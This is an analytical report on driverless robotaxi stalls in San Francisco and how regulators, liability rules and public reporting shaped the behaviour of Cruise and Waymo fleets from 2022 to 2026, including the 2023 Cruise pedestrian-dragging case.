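No comparable fleet went through the blackout under different rules, so the blackout can't show whether a company whose stalls had been publicly reported for years, or that had paid for every delay, would have dropped the confirmation rule sooner. Tesla said its cars in the city kept running, but they had human drivers.

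The blackout also does not show how much the rule contributed to safety. Remote workers approved some of Waymo's crossings, but the company has not said how many, or how often workers told a car to keep waiting. If workers approved nearly every request, the checks delayed traffic for very little benefit, but if they often refused, some of the stalls may have prevented crashes.

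## Do liability and permit risk punish stalls as well as crashes?

A company that loses its permit in a city earns nothing there, and one that injures somebody may pay millions. If regulators revoked permits over blocked streets, or courts awarded damages for them, a stall could cost far more than the few dollars a company usually spends to resolve one. The table lists the main official actions involving Cruise and Waymo since 2022, including those in which regulators heard complaints about stalls but imposed no penalty.

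| Date | Action | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to August 2024 | NHTSA investigates Cruise | Hard braking and stalls | Recall for hard braking only |
| August 10, 2023 | CPUC votes on expansion by Cruise and Waymo | Companies' applications, opposed by the city over stalls | Approval |
| August 2023 | DMV and Cruise agree on a fleet cut | Collision with a fire engine | Half of Cruise's San Francisco fleet leaves the road |
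| October 24, 2023 | DMV suspends Cruise's driverless permits | A car drags a pedestrian, and Cruise does not point this out | No driverless service in California |
| November 2023 | Cruise recalls its software | The same collision | New response after a collision |
| May 2026 | Waymo files a recall | Driving on flooded roads | Recall |
| June 2026 | Waymo recalls 3,871 cars | 13 incidents in construction zones | No freeway driving until an update |
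| July 8, 2026 | NHTSA warns developers | Cars that enter emergency scenes or block crews | Meetings, but no penalty |
| August 14, 2026 | CPUC staff rule on Waymo's expansion | Waymo's application, with a protest citing the blackout | Approval |
| November 11, 2026 | DMV restricts Waymo's permit | Cars that enter a construction closure or try to pass police | No freeway driving in California |
| November 19, 2026 | Waymo files two recalls | Closed freeway lanes, and a collision where an officer was directing traffic | Freeway pause and a software update |

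### Has a stall alone ever cost a company its permit?

Nothing in this record shows a regulator suspending or restricting a permit because of stalls alone. Regulators considered stalls at least four times, and the company kept its permit each time.

NHTSA's 2022 investigation came closest to treating stalls as a safety defect. At the start, NHTSA estimated that Cruise had 242 cars and knew of three crashes with two injuries. Its staff had noticed the problem while reviewing crash reports filed under the Standing General Order. Over the next 20 months, they examined 7,632 hard-braking events and found that Cruise's cars had contributed to ten crashes, according to NHTSA's record of closing the case. Four of those crashes injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Cruise presented data showing that its newer software braked hard less often, but NHTSA still asked the company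 to file a recall in July 2024, according to Smart Cities Dive.

The stalls led to no recall. NHTSA concluded that their risk depended heavily on where the car stopped and whether other drivers could see its hazard lights, and it found no crash or injury among the cases it reviewed. Crash-only reporting may have contributed to this result, because investigators found individual braking incidents through crash reports, while a stall that only delayed an ambulance would have produced no report. But NHTSA also asked Cruise for data on stalls and gathered information from five other operators before deciding not to treat stalls as a defect.

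The braking recall does show that excessive caution can lead regulators to act, in this case after it had contributed to crashes. The recall covered cars that braked for a danger they had misjudged, which put them at risk of being hit from behind.

The CPUC's vote of August 2023 is a clearer case of tolerance for stalls. The commission gave its approval even though it acknowledged in its resolution that Cruise's cars had interfered with first responders, transit, construction workers and traffic. A week before the vote, the San Francisco Chronicle had described a Cruise car blocking traffic for about 30 minutes at Scott and Oak Streets, where a fire had knocked out the traffic signal. San Francisco (2023) asked the commission to put the approval on hold, citing more than 600 incidents reported by residents and city staff, and objected that it had set no limit on fleet size and no conditions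 tied to the cars' performance. Cruise had 390 cars at the time and planned to run several times as many within six months.

The following week offers a rough comparison between a stall and a crash. On August 11, the day after the vote, ten Cruise cars stalled in North Beach. On August 17 a Cruise car collided with a fire engine on its way to an emergency, and the car's passenger went to the hospital. Cruise then agreed with state officials to halve its San Francisco fleet during their investigation (Hetzner, 2023, *GM's Cruise agrees to immediately take half its robotaxis off*). The stalls may have made the DMV quicker to act, but the cut came only after the crash.

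In 2026 the division of responsibility between two agencies left a gap in the oversight of stalls. San Diego's transit agency protested Waymo's expansion, warning that the robotaxis could shut down and block streets or trolley tracks. The CPUC staff replied that the DMV was responsible for whether the cars could operate safely on public roads. But the DMV had approved the expansion on November 21, 2025, a month before the San Francisco blackout. Neither agency's approval therefore depended on a finding about how the cars behaved during the blackout. The DMV could still have reopened the matter under its own powers.

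The strongest official criticism of stalls came in July 2026, when NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless cars. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, described cars that had driven into emergency scenes and others that had blocked ambulances and firefighters. He called a car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public" and said emergency scenes are not edge cases. He noted that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail.

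Morrison gave companies until the end of the month to present solutions and said NHTSA would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to address serious safety problems. But Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* pointed out that the agency had not opened an investigation into the issue and that it was unclear how NHTSA would punish a company for obstruction.

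### What regulators punished in 2026

Most of the action against Waymo in 2026 concerned cars that kept going when they should have stopped or turned back. *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall* (Curry, 2026) reported 13 incidents in construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area during April and May. Waymo took its cars off freeways in May and filed a recall in June. It had also filed a recall over flooded roads.

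The problem returned after Waymo resumed freeway service. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another then tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). It added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit rather than suspending the permit (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The restriction stays until Waymo corrects the problem (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

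Waymo counted eleven closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 9, none of which caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company recalled 4,488 cars, apparently its whole fleet. As of November 30, Waymo had no permanent fix and was keeping its cars off freeways.

The freeway ban shows that a company can lose part of its permit even if its cars haven't hit anyone. Besides punishing the crashes that companies have to report, regulators act when a moving car puts people in danger. They have been much slower to act when a stationary car does.

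Regulators' tolerance of stalls in 2023 is a poor guide to what they will accept later, because they have become stricter about other hazards. In May and June 2023, Cruise cars twice entered work zones on San Francisco streets and stopped only when a flagger stepped in front of them. One of the cars circled the block and came back two more times. The CPUC still approved Cruise's expansion that August. The response in 2026 was harsher, partly because of freeway speeds.

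Waymo's other November recall may make its cars wait longer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, then had its view of the officer blocked, and a collision followed. Rivers described the fault as a failure to stay stopped. If the updated car stays stopped after losing sight of an officer, it will avoid that kind of collision, but it may also stay stopped after the officer has finished directing traffic.

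NHTSA was also asking that month why Waymos still passed stopped school buses after a software update meant to prevent it. A company that wants to satisfy the regulator has reason here too to make its cars stop more readily. The freeway ban could also add to stalls by sending trips onto city streets, which have more intersections and double-parked trucks.

### The Cruise collision of October 2, 2023

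At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a woman entered a crosswalk at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco against a red light. A Nissan driver hit her, threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane, and fled. The Cruise car steered right and braked hard, but it ran over her before it stopped.

The car then tried to pull over while she was underneath it. It traveled about 20 feet, reached 7 miles per hour, and stopped again with her still trapped, according to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023). She survived with serious injuries. It was the first time a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles of driving.

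Cruise had designed its cars to pull over after some collisions and stay still after others, depending on who else was involved, where the impact occurred and how severe it seemed. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the aim was to minimize safety risks and "other disruption". A car that pulls over no longer blocks the lane. That night, the software mistook the collision for a side impact and chose to pull over.

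Exponent, an engineering firm that General Motors hired to analyze the collision, found that several errors led to that choice. The car failed to locate the woman, misidentified which part of it had hit her, and miscalculated its own location (Carrier Management (2024)).

The recall covered 950 copies of the driverless software. Cruise changed the part that detects collisions and selects a response, so that a car in the same circumstances would stay where it was. Cruise estimated that, without the change, a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet driving four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would cover those distances in 2.5 to 25 weeks.

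### Why the collision favors staying put

Fortune reported in May 2024 that Cruise had settled with the woman for between $8 million and $12 million. If every such collision cost $8 million, Cruise's estimate of their frequency would imply an expected cost of 8 to 80 cents a mile. That is probably too high, because many of these collisions would do less harm. But retrieving stalled cars cost Cruise only about a cent a mile, by the estimate in the section on costs.

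Using the same figures, suppose that staying put after an impact leads to a $120 retrieval, and that moving with a person under the car leads to an $8 million settlement. Staying put is then cheaper on average whenever the chance that someone is underneath exceeds about 1 in 67,000. After a collision with a pedestrian, no car could reasonably estimate the chance to be lower than that.

Regulators and emergency crews also wanted the car to stay still. First responders told Cruise's remote staff several times to keep it parked while they freed the woman. Later that month, an NHTSA official told Cruise that many at the agency were "concerned that you didn't stay stopped", according to an employee's notes. The notes are quoted in Cruise (2024), a filing that contains the law firm Quinn Emanuel's report on the company's conduct.

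The Cruise case is much less relevant to a car that halts at traffic cones without having touched anyone. Nobody is trapped under that car, and by staying put it may be blocking an ambulance. The Cruise car moved because its software had misidentified what had happened, not because the software had detected a risk to the woman and moved the car anyway. Stopping at a lower level of uncertainty would therefore have helped only if the software's uncertainty estimate had also risen.

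A company can guard against such errors with a blunter rule that keeps a car still after any impact that might involve a person. But that rule also causes stalls. Two months earlier, Cruise had traced part of the North Beach stall to a pedestrian who touched a car. If cars wait for a human check after every suspected contact, people can stop them on purpose.

### Did Cruise lose its permit for the crash or for what it left out?

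The DMV gave two reasons for suspending Cruise: the cars were not safe for the public because they might be unable to respond properly after hitting a pedestrian, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. DMV officials said that the video Cruise showed them on October 3 ended at the car's first stop, and that they learned about the dragging from another agency. They received the full footage on October 13.

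Many Cruise employees, however, said they had played the full 45-second video for regulators, although internet problems may have kept officials from seeing all of it. Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with officials. Those who briefed the regulators did not mention it because they expected officials to see it in the video. The firm found no evidence of an intent to deceive and said Cruise had brought the suspension on itself. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any regulators.

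The DMV's safety finding did not depend on what Cruise had disclosed. The suspension ended driverless testing as well as commercial service, but California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) allowed Cruise to continue testing with safety drivers. An agency worried only about honesty would have had less reason to treat driverless cars differently from cars with safety drivers. The suspension may therefore have given other companies a reason to make their cars stop more often, as well as a reason to tell regulators everything.

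The consequences went beyond the settlement. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and the Justice Department $500,000 over its incomplete crash reports, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis at the end of that year. When NHTSA closed a separate investigation into Cruise's behavior around pedestrians in January 2025, it noted that none of the company's driverless systems remained on public roads.

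No stall has cost a company anything comparable. Even a very small chance of such a loss from a crash could affect how readily a company sets its cars to stop. If one crash in 10,000 led to a $1 billion loss, the average cost of a crash would rise by $100,000. In the earlier invented example, that would lower the stopping threshold by a third.

### Who can sue over a crash, and who over a delay?

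The woman dragged by the Cruise car had an unusually clear claim because her injuries were severe, the car had recorded them happening, and she knew which company owned it. Police found the Nissan's driver most at fault and also cited the woman for entering the road. But the dragging was a separate movement by the Cruise car alone, so Cruise could not blame the other driver for all of her injuries.

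People delayed by a stall usually have no legal claim. American courts generally do not award damages for negligence that causes lost time or money but no injury or property damage. The California Supreme Court applied this principle in 2019 to businesses that lost customers because of the Aliso Canyon gas leak. The 140 passengers who had to get off a San Francisco train blocked by a stalled Cruise car would have faced the same obstacle, and none of them had lost enough to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

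A patient who sues over a late ambulance usually has to show that the delay more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose, hypothetically, that 50 of every 100 patients with a certain condition die when the ambulance is on time, and 60 die when it is ten minutes late. The delay then causes ten deaths, but the chance that it made the difference for any one of the 60 patients who died is only 10 in 60, or about 17%. Each family could therefore lose in court, and the robotaxi company would pay nothing for the ten deaths.

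The patient also has to trace the delay to a particular car, and may not even learn that a robotaxi was in the way. A company can reply that the ambulance had room to pass, as Cruise did in 2023, or that failed signals and congestion during a blackout would have delayed the ambulance anyway.

None of the ambulance delays described in this report is known to have led to a settlement, but trial lawyers are paying attention. Amy Witherite, who founded a law firm, told Axios after NHTSA's letter that Waymo's incidents amounted to a track record. But even she presented the issue as whether cities should let the cars stay on their streets, rather than who should receive damages.

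California's stall reports could make such claims easier to prove. A patient's lawyer could compare the times and places in those reports with the ambulance's log. If lawyers can obtain the data, reporting rules can make a stall more expensive through lawsuits as well as bad publicity.

A stall can also cause an ordinary crash, for example when another driver hits the stopped car. The injured person then has the usual evidence, although the company can argue that the driver should have seen a stationary car with its hazard lights on. Liability therefore gives companies some reason to avoid stopping on fast roads, but very little on slow city streets, where a stopped car mostly delays other people.

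### California's new enforcement powers

According to Covington, since July 2026 California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when they see an apparent traffic violation, and the company must respond within 72 hours. The notice records the violation with the company and the DMV, but it is not a traffic ticket with a set fine.

An officer could write a notice for some stalls, since blocking an intersection or failing to make way for an ambulance can violate traffic law. But a car that waits 90 seconds at a confusing row of cones may not have broken any rule. An officer must also be there and have time to write the notice. San Francisco's officers often didn't log their encounters with stalled robotaxis, and they may often skip writing notices too.

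The requirement that first responders be able to reach a person at the company within 30 seconds bears more directly on stalls. It could shorten how long a stopped car blocks the way, though it does not make a car less likely to stop. Meeting the limit need not cost much. If each of the 31 hotline calls during the blackout had taken five minutes to handle, they would have kept one worker busy for about half of the five hours in which they came. A few dedicated staff could have answered nearly all of them promptly, unless the calls were tightly bunched. However, the rule sets no deadline for moving the car after the call is answered.

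Local officials can also send companies an emergency message marking an area to avoid. Within two minutes, companies must direct their cars to leave the area and stay out. This could prevent stalls by keeping cars away from a fire or failed traffic signals, but an instruction to leave does little for a car that has already stalled there if it cannot plan a way out.

The DMV's power to limit a fleet may matter more. Under the 2026 rules, it can restrict how many cars a company runs, or where they drive, without suspending the service. The August 2023 cut to Cruise's fleet depended on the company's agreement. A limited penalty is easier to use against stalls, since officials who would hesitate to shut down a popular service over blocked lanes might still keep some of its cars out of downtown at rush hour. Taking 100 of Waymo's roughly 1,000 San Francisco cars off the road for 30 days would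 cost the company about $1.1 million in fares, based on the average takings estimated earlier.

The legal standard gives the DMV less room to act on stalls. Covington notes that the DMV may revoke a permit if a company's cars pose an imminent hazard or an unreasonable risk of "accident, death, injury, or exacerbating injury". A stall that keeps an ambulance from a patient could arguably exacerbate an injury, but it would be much harder to apply that wording to one that holds up a bus for 40 minutes. The DMV can also demand information from a company about traffic violations or risky behavior, which would let it investigate a pattern of stalls before deciding on a penalty. The rules may be changed or repealed, because the Teamsters union has promised to challenge them and some state and federal policymakers have promised to undo them.

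### Can a threat work if regulators never carry it out?

Companies may take the risk of penalties for stalls seriously even if none have been imposed. A driver may likewise obey the speed limit for years to avoid fines and never have to pay one. If the threat of losing a permit works well, companies will prevent the stalls that would have led to penalties, so there will be no penalties on record.

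Even a small chance of a penalty could add a large expected cost. A 30-day suspension in San Francisco would cost Waymo about $11.4 million in fares. If managers thought a failure like the blackout carried a 5% chance of a suspension, the expected cost would be $570,000, more than five times the highest estimate of what the stops and retrievals cost that evening. A one-in-a-million chance that a single stall leads to a suspension would add about $11 to the stall's expected cost. In the invented example, where a stall costs $20, that would raise the stopping threshold by more than half.

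But the record doesn't show whether the chance is one in a million or one in 100 million, and at the lower figure the threat adds only 11 cents. Companies have to guess, and their guesses should have fallen since 2022, because NHTSA investigated stalls and took no action on them, and the CPUC approved two expansions over objections about blocked streets. Morrison's letter and the DMV's new powers may have made the threat somewhat more believable again.

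Companies respond to regulators before a formal order forces them to. Cruise accepted the fleet cut while the investigation was open. In November 2026 Waymo stopped driving on freeways across the country, although California's order applied only within the state. Both companies were reacting to what moving cars had done, so these cases show that permit risk can change a company's behavior, but not that it changes how companies handle stalls. Waymo's quick changes after the blackout, made while it needed the CPUC's approval to expand, are better evidence of that, but publicity and ordinary engineering could also explain them.

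Permit risk is also uneven, because a regulator is likely to notice dozens of cars blocking intersections or one car blocking an ambulance, but unlikely to notice a car that waits three minutes at traffic cones late at night. A company therefore has good reason to prevent mass failures and clear conspicuous stalls quickly, but much less reason to change how readily its cars stop on an ordinary street. That could explain why Waymo's roadside crews dealt with the most disruptive stalls first.

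## How has fleet behaviour changed since the backlash of 2023?

Reports of robotaxi trouble in San Francisco peaked in August 2023 and fell steeply after Cruise left the streets that October. Waymo later made its cars more assertive, but by spring 2026 emergency officials were telling NHTSA that the cars had become worse again in some areas where they had improved. Nobody outside the companies has a continuous count of stalls per mile for these years, so the evidence comes from complaints, fire department paperwork, company statements and scattered trip totals.

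### What San Francisco counted in 2023

The City and County of San Francisco (2023) told NHTSA that it had processed reports of 431 incidents involving driverless Cruise cars by August 16. It had counted 48 in September 2022, but the two figures measure different things. The 48 were all cars that had stopped in traffic, identified from 911 calls and social media posts. The 431 also included cars that failed to yield or drove into work zones. That count drew on reports from transit operators, firefighters and street crews, and SFMTA removed the duplicates.

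Most of the 431 incidents still involved a car stopping where it shouldn't have. Where the city knew the location, more than a quarter were in an intersection or crosswalk. More than 60% were on the 12% of the city's street miles that account for most of its severe and fatal injuries. Those streets are busy and probably had more robotaxis and more witnesses, so the figures don't show that a car was more likely to stall there.

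The city knew it was missing many incidents, because street staff such as school crossing guards often had no time to report them. In *CPUC Status Conference*, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) put the total for Cruise and Waymo at almost 600 incidents by early August and said this was probably a fraction of the true number.

The count could also have risen because more people were reporting incidents. The city's monthly total rose from 30 in February 2023 to 96 in March, according to SFist's *SF Says Driverless Car Problems Skyrocketing* (2023). Yet drivers on Muni, the city's transit system, reported a steady two Cruise incidents a month that year. Two a month is a small sample, and Cruise carried most of its passengers late at night, when few buses run. Still, if the cars had begun causing three times as many problems, Muni drivers' reports might have increased too.

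Mission Local (2023) published 55 of the firefighters' own reports, most of them from May or later. Their reporting became more thorough over the same months. In June the fire department began filing the reports as "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" instead of "Unusual Occurrence". One firefighter's report includes a note that its writer had been "admonished for sparse details", according to The Frisc's *Cruise Robotaxis Were Banned From SF Streets*.

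Mission Local described 15 of the reports in detail. In ten of them, the main problem was a car stopped in the way, and at least five of those ten involved Waymo. On May 9, for example, a Waymo stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station. A firefighter leaned in through the window to talk to Waymo's attendant, who said neither of them could move the car. The window closed while they were talking, and the truck had to drive around the block.

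The length of a stall also depended on people at the scene. On July 28 a firefighter put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car that had come too close to a fire truck. Cruise asked the crew to remove the cone so that the company could move the car remotely, but the firefighter left it on until a Cruise worker arrived. This appears to be the incident that the city's filing lists as taking 17 minutes to clear.

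Understanding AI compared the fire department's reports with the distance driven. Cruise and Waymo had covered more than four million miles in San Francisco since the start of 2023, so about 60 incidents came to fewer than one per 60,000 miles. There is no equivalent figure for human drivers. Two emergency doctors told Understanding AI that people often get in the way of ambulances, although people rarely freeze for minutes.

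Both companies' cars stopped by default when unsure, so the city's reports record the results of a deliberate policy as well as of malfunctions.

### Two explanations for the stall in North Beach

Cruise cars had stopped as a group before ten of them stalled in North Beach on August 11, 2023. On June 28, 2022, 13 Cruise cars blocked several lanes of Gough Street, and it took hours to remove them. In March 2023, General Motors and Cruise told NHTSA that they had made technical and operational improvements and had seen no cluster of similar size since.

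The city's records are consistent with that statement, since the largest cluster in those nine months had six cars. But groups of eight or more stalled on May 11 and May 12. The city's table lists 28 incidents with two or more Cruise cars between September 2022 and June 2023, although the accompanying text gives the total as 21.

The music festival that Cruise first blamed for overloading the phone network was in Golden Gate Park, more than four miles from the ten stalled cars. Cruise had told NHTSA that its planned Origin shuttle would carry SIM cards from three phone companies. If the connection still failed, the shuttle would keep driving for a set time unless it needed customer support or remote assistance. City officials inferred that either at least some of the ten cars had needed help from a person or the festival had defeated these safeguards.

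On August 16, Cruise changed its explanation and blamed a pedestrian for touching a car. It said the overloaded network had instead affected a separate series of incidents, as people were leaving the festival.

If the network was to blame, the cars stalled because they relied on remote staff they could not reach, and software that needed less help would have kept them moving. If the touch was to blame, the first car stopped because it might have hit someone, and crash reporting and liability both encourage that kind of caution. Neither account fully explains why ten cars stopped, and Cruise replaced one with the other within a week, so North Beach is weak evidence for any single explanation.

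### How much of the later decline was due to Cruise's absence?

SFMTA counted 877 incidents in 2023, according to The Frisc. The monthly total peaked at 200 in August, when the CPUC approved both companies' expansion, and was down to ten in November, the first full month after the DMV suspended Cruise.

Cruise accounted for about 72% of the reports up to mid-August (431 of almost 600). If its share of August's 200 reports was the same, Waymo had 56 that month. In November Waymo had ten at most, a drop of at least 82%. On this estimate, Cruise's departure explains about three-quarters of the overall decline, and the rest has another cause.

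Cruise's share in August may have been higher, because its cars were in the news that month. The table shows how the result changes, assuming all ten November reports concerned Waymo.

| Cruise's share of August reports | Waymo reports in August | Waymo reports in November | Fall for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 56 | 10 | 82% |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | 75% |
| 90% | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | None |

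Reports about Waymo also fell, unless Cruise accounted for at least 95% of August's reports. Waymo probably wasn't driving less. According to SFMTA, reports about Waymo had been increasing earlier in 2023 as it ran more cars without drivers. By spring 2024, even without Cruise, driverless cars in California were covering about three times as many miles with passengers as the previous summer.

Julia Friedlander, who manages SFMTA's policy on automated driving, told The Frisc about Waymo that "it's reasonable to think they were doing a better job last year". She added that no regulator had the data to make a clear judgment.

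Fire department figures also fell. *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline*, a short item about data the San Francisco Chronicle obtained from the department, attributes most of the drop to Cruise's absence. Like SFMTA's count, it does not divide the incidents by miles driven.

That autumn, San Francisco's emergency department also began sending companies electronic alerts with the location of each active fire and the distance to keep from it, according to SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023). Both companies also said they had improved their software. The presentation, given on the day of Cruise's suspension, said it was too early to know whether these changes would help.

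An alert can prevent a stall by keeping the car away from a fire scene, even if the software is no better at recognizing one. The fire department had asked for alerts, a way for firefighters to drive a stalled car, and a way to talk to remote staff without leaning through a window. Waymo told Understanding AI that its cars could already be driven manually and that it was testing audio audible outside the car. None of the three requests needed a technical breakthrough, so existing technology could have prevented some of the earlier trouble.

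Public attention probably faded too. SFMTA relied heavily on second-hand reports from social media, and people had more reason to post a video of a stalled robotaxi in the week of the CPUC's vote than three months later. Ten reports in November could therefore mean fewer stalls, less interest in them, or both.

A requirement to report stalls cannot have caused the decline directly, because California didn't impose one until January 2025, though Waymo knew from May 2023 that the CPUC was considering it and could have started to prepare. Pressure from the city, better software and the fire alerts are more direct explanations.

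The decline is also not evidence that Cruise's suspension immediately made Waymo's cars more hesitant. If Waymo had responded within weeks by making its cars stop more often, reports about them should have gone up. But November may have been too early to see the effect of any software change.

### More trips, but fewer public figures

Robotaxis made 3,576 trips in San Francisco in March 2022 and 400,731 in December 2024, according to SFCTA's *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025). If the rate of stalls per trip had stayed the same, stalls would have risen 112-fold along with trips. The companies would have had to cut that rate by 99% to keep the number of stalls constant.

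No count shows whether stalls became less common after the 2023 backlash, but they continued. In early 2024 three Waymos blocked an Uber as it tried to back away from two fire engines on Nob Hill, The Frisc reported. That November, SFCTA's *Update on AV Operations & Regulatory Developments* (2024) listed four main concerns about the cars' operations. The first was stops that interfered with emergency crews, transit and other road users. The others were poor responses to people directing traffic, slow communication with emergency crews, and driving errors that would earn a human driver a ticket.

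In a letter to SFCTA's board that month, Waymo (2024) said its cars successfully handled hundreds of encounters with emergency vehicles and scenes every day, and that it had changed its software in response to first responders' feedback. The letter doesn't include the number of encounters that went badly, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from it.

The public record then became less complete. In 2025 Waymo stopped disclosing its number of trips in San Francisco, just as it began sending stall reports to the CPUC. The first reports were heavily redacted, and the CPUC's website listed some companies' confidentiality claims as "under review" more than three years after they were made. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have addressed gaps in the data. The public had no list of stalls comparable to the one of the 681 robotaxi collisions reported in San Francisco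 between July 2021 and May 2025.

Incident rates in 2023 and 2025 can be roughly compared. In August 2023 the city received an average of 6.5 incident reports a day. KALW (2023) reported that nearly 500 robotaxis were on its streets daily, some with safety drivers, so there were about 1.3 reports per 100 cars per day. On December 13, 2025, the Saturday before the blackout, SFMTA identified six incidents between 2 p.m. and midnight. Waymo had roughly 1,000 cars in the city by then, so there were about 0.6 incidents per 100 cars in those ten hours.

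The rate per car that Saturday would have been nearly as high as in August 2023 if the other 14 hours produced another six incidents, and less than half as high if they produced none. One Saturday is also a poor sample, and SFMTA may have searched its records more carefully after the blackout. So although the rate per trip probably fell between 2023 and 2025, the city's figures don't establish a large improvement per car.

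### Why Waymo made its cars more assertive

By late 2025, Waymo was trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupted traffic and held back its growth in San Francisco. A rider from Pacific Heights told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown because they weren't agile enough. One had kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She now takes them downtown without hesitation and thinks they maneuver as well as an Uber driver, or perhaps better.

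Waymo's stated reason fits the commercial explanation. A car stuck behind a moving crew earns nothing and annoys its passenger. As the fleet grows, more of the vehicles held up by a stalled Waymo are other Waymos, so the company bears more of the delay itself. Stalls that did the company little harm when it had 200 cars in the city can become an obstacle to running 1,000.

The timing is also consistent with the reporting explanation, because Waymo had been filing stall reports since January 2025. But Ludwick, the Waymo manager whom Bindley interviewed, talked about disruption and growth and did not mention reporting. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, since a manager might prefer to give those reasons in public even if reporting mattered.

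The change was selective. In the month the article appeared, Waymo's cars were stopping at dark traffic signals to request confirmation. A company that responds to its everyday costs would deal with double-parked vehicles first, because they get in the way daily and citywide signal failures are rare.

Better perception could have produced much of the same behavior. If Waymo had only raised the stopping threshold, crashes should have become more frequent. The company's published record doesn't suggest a large increase. Over 25 million miles up to July 2024, Waymo reported 72% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the company was still presenting data that showed far fewer serious injury crashes. But totals covering several years can hide a recent change.

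The cars also broke traffic rules by crossing double yellow lines to get around obstacles. In San Bruno, south of San Francisco, police pulled over a Waymo after it made an illegal U-turn, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Assertive driving plausibly explains the line crossings, since they get the car past something that would otherwise stop it, but the U-turn could just as well have come from a sign the software missed or a mistake in its map.

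### Did the cars get worse again in 2026?

In spring 2026, first responders from San Francisco and Austin met privately with NHTSA. Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs San Francisco's Department of Emergency Management, told the agency that they were seeing "backsliding of some things that had been improved upon". Officials complained that Waymo's cars froze when they had to deal with people at an emergency scene, and that reaching anyone at the company could take too long. Wired first reported the meeting, and Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse* summarized Wired's account.

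Waymo told Wired that it had contacted San Francisco officials to set up clearer lines of communication. This step addresses the complaint about slow contact, but not the one about cars freezing.

Carroll's judgment deserves some weight because her department had dealt with robotaxis since the early complaints and she acknowledged that things had improved in between. But the account of the meeting gives no figures for how often the cars froze in any year. The meeting also took place within months of the blackout and of the Austin shooting at which a Waymo blocked an ambulance, and the officials would have had both events in mind.

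Other evidence from 2026 confirms that there was a problem but doesn't show that it had grown. In July NHTSA described a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders over the previous several months, but didn't compare it to earlier years. Maxwell, summarizing a CNN investigation, reported disruption to emergency crews and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

Some of the problems officials described had probably never been fixed. San Francisco told NHTSA in August 2023 that its staff saw Cruise cars misunderstand human traffic control every day, and SFCTA still listed poor responses to people directing traffic as a problem in November 2024. By then, Waymo had trained 1,765 of the city's first responders, up from about 900 in mid-2023. Such training can teach firefighters how to move a car but doesn't help the software understand their hand signals.

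The cars could have become better at passing delivery trucks while still freezing at fires. A fleet passes double-parked vehicles constantly, so engineers have plenty of examples to learn from, while each emergency scene is laid out differently and people there direct traffic with gestures and shouted instructions. A mistake near firefighters could also be much worse than a scrape with a parked truck. In the decision model, the cost of a crash (C) is higher at a fire, so a car that is equally unsure in both places should stop more readily at the fire.

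Fleet growth could also make the situation feel worse even as the cars improve, because firefighters notice how many cars get in their way during a shift rather than how many miles the cars drive between incidents. Waymo had about 200 cars on the street on a typical day in June 2024, according to The Frisc, and roughly 1,000 in San Francisco by the end of 2025. If each car had stalled half as often, the city would still have had two and a half times as many stalls.

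That explains an increase in incidents, but not the return of mistakes that the cars had stopped making, which is what "backsliding" suggests. A software update can undo an earlier fix, for example if engineers retrain the system on new situations and it handles old ones worse. Waymo's cars receive regular updates, so this is possible, but the officials' account doesn't identify an update or a date.

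Expansion into new areas is another possible cause. By August 2026 Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas, and The Star reported that its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. Suppose, with invented figures, that the cars stall on one trip in 1,000 in familiar cities and three in 1,000 in new ones. If new cities' share of trips rises from 10% to 40%, the national average rises from 1.2 to 1.8 stalls per 1,000 trips, even though the rate hasn't changed in either group of cities.

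This could affect national figures and complaints from newer cities. It explains Carroll's complaint less well, because Waymo had served San Francisco for years. However, new types of trip within the city could have had a similar effect.

Crash-only reporting doesn't explain why the cars would have frozen more in 2026 than in 2025, because California's rules had changed to require Waymo to report its stalls. Confidentiality may have weakened the pressure to reduce stalls, but weak pressure wouldn't cause more of them. The 2026 recalls over flooded roads and construction zones can't have caused the spring complaints either, because the recalls came later.

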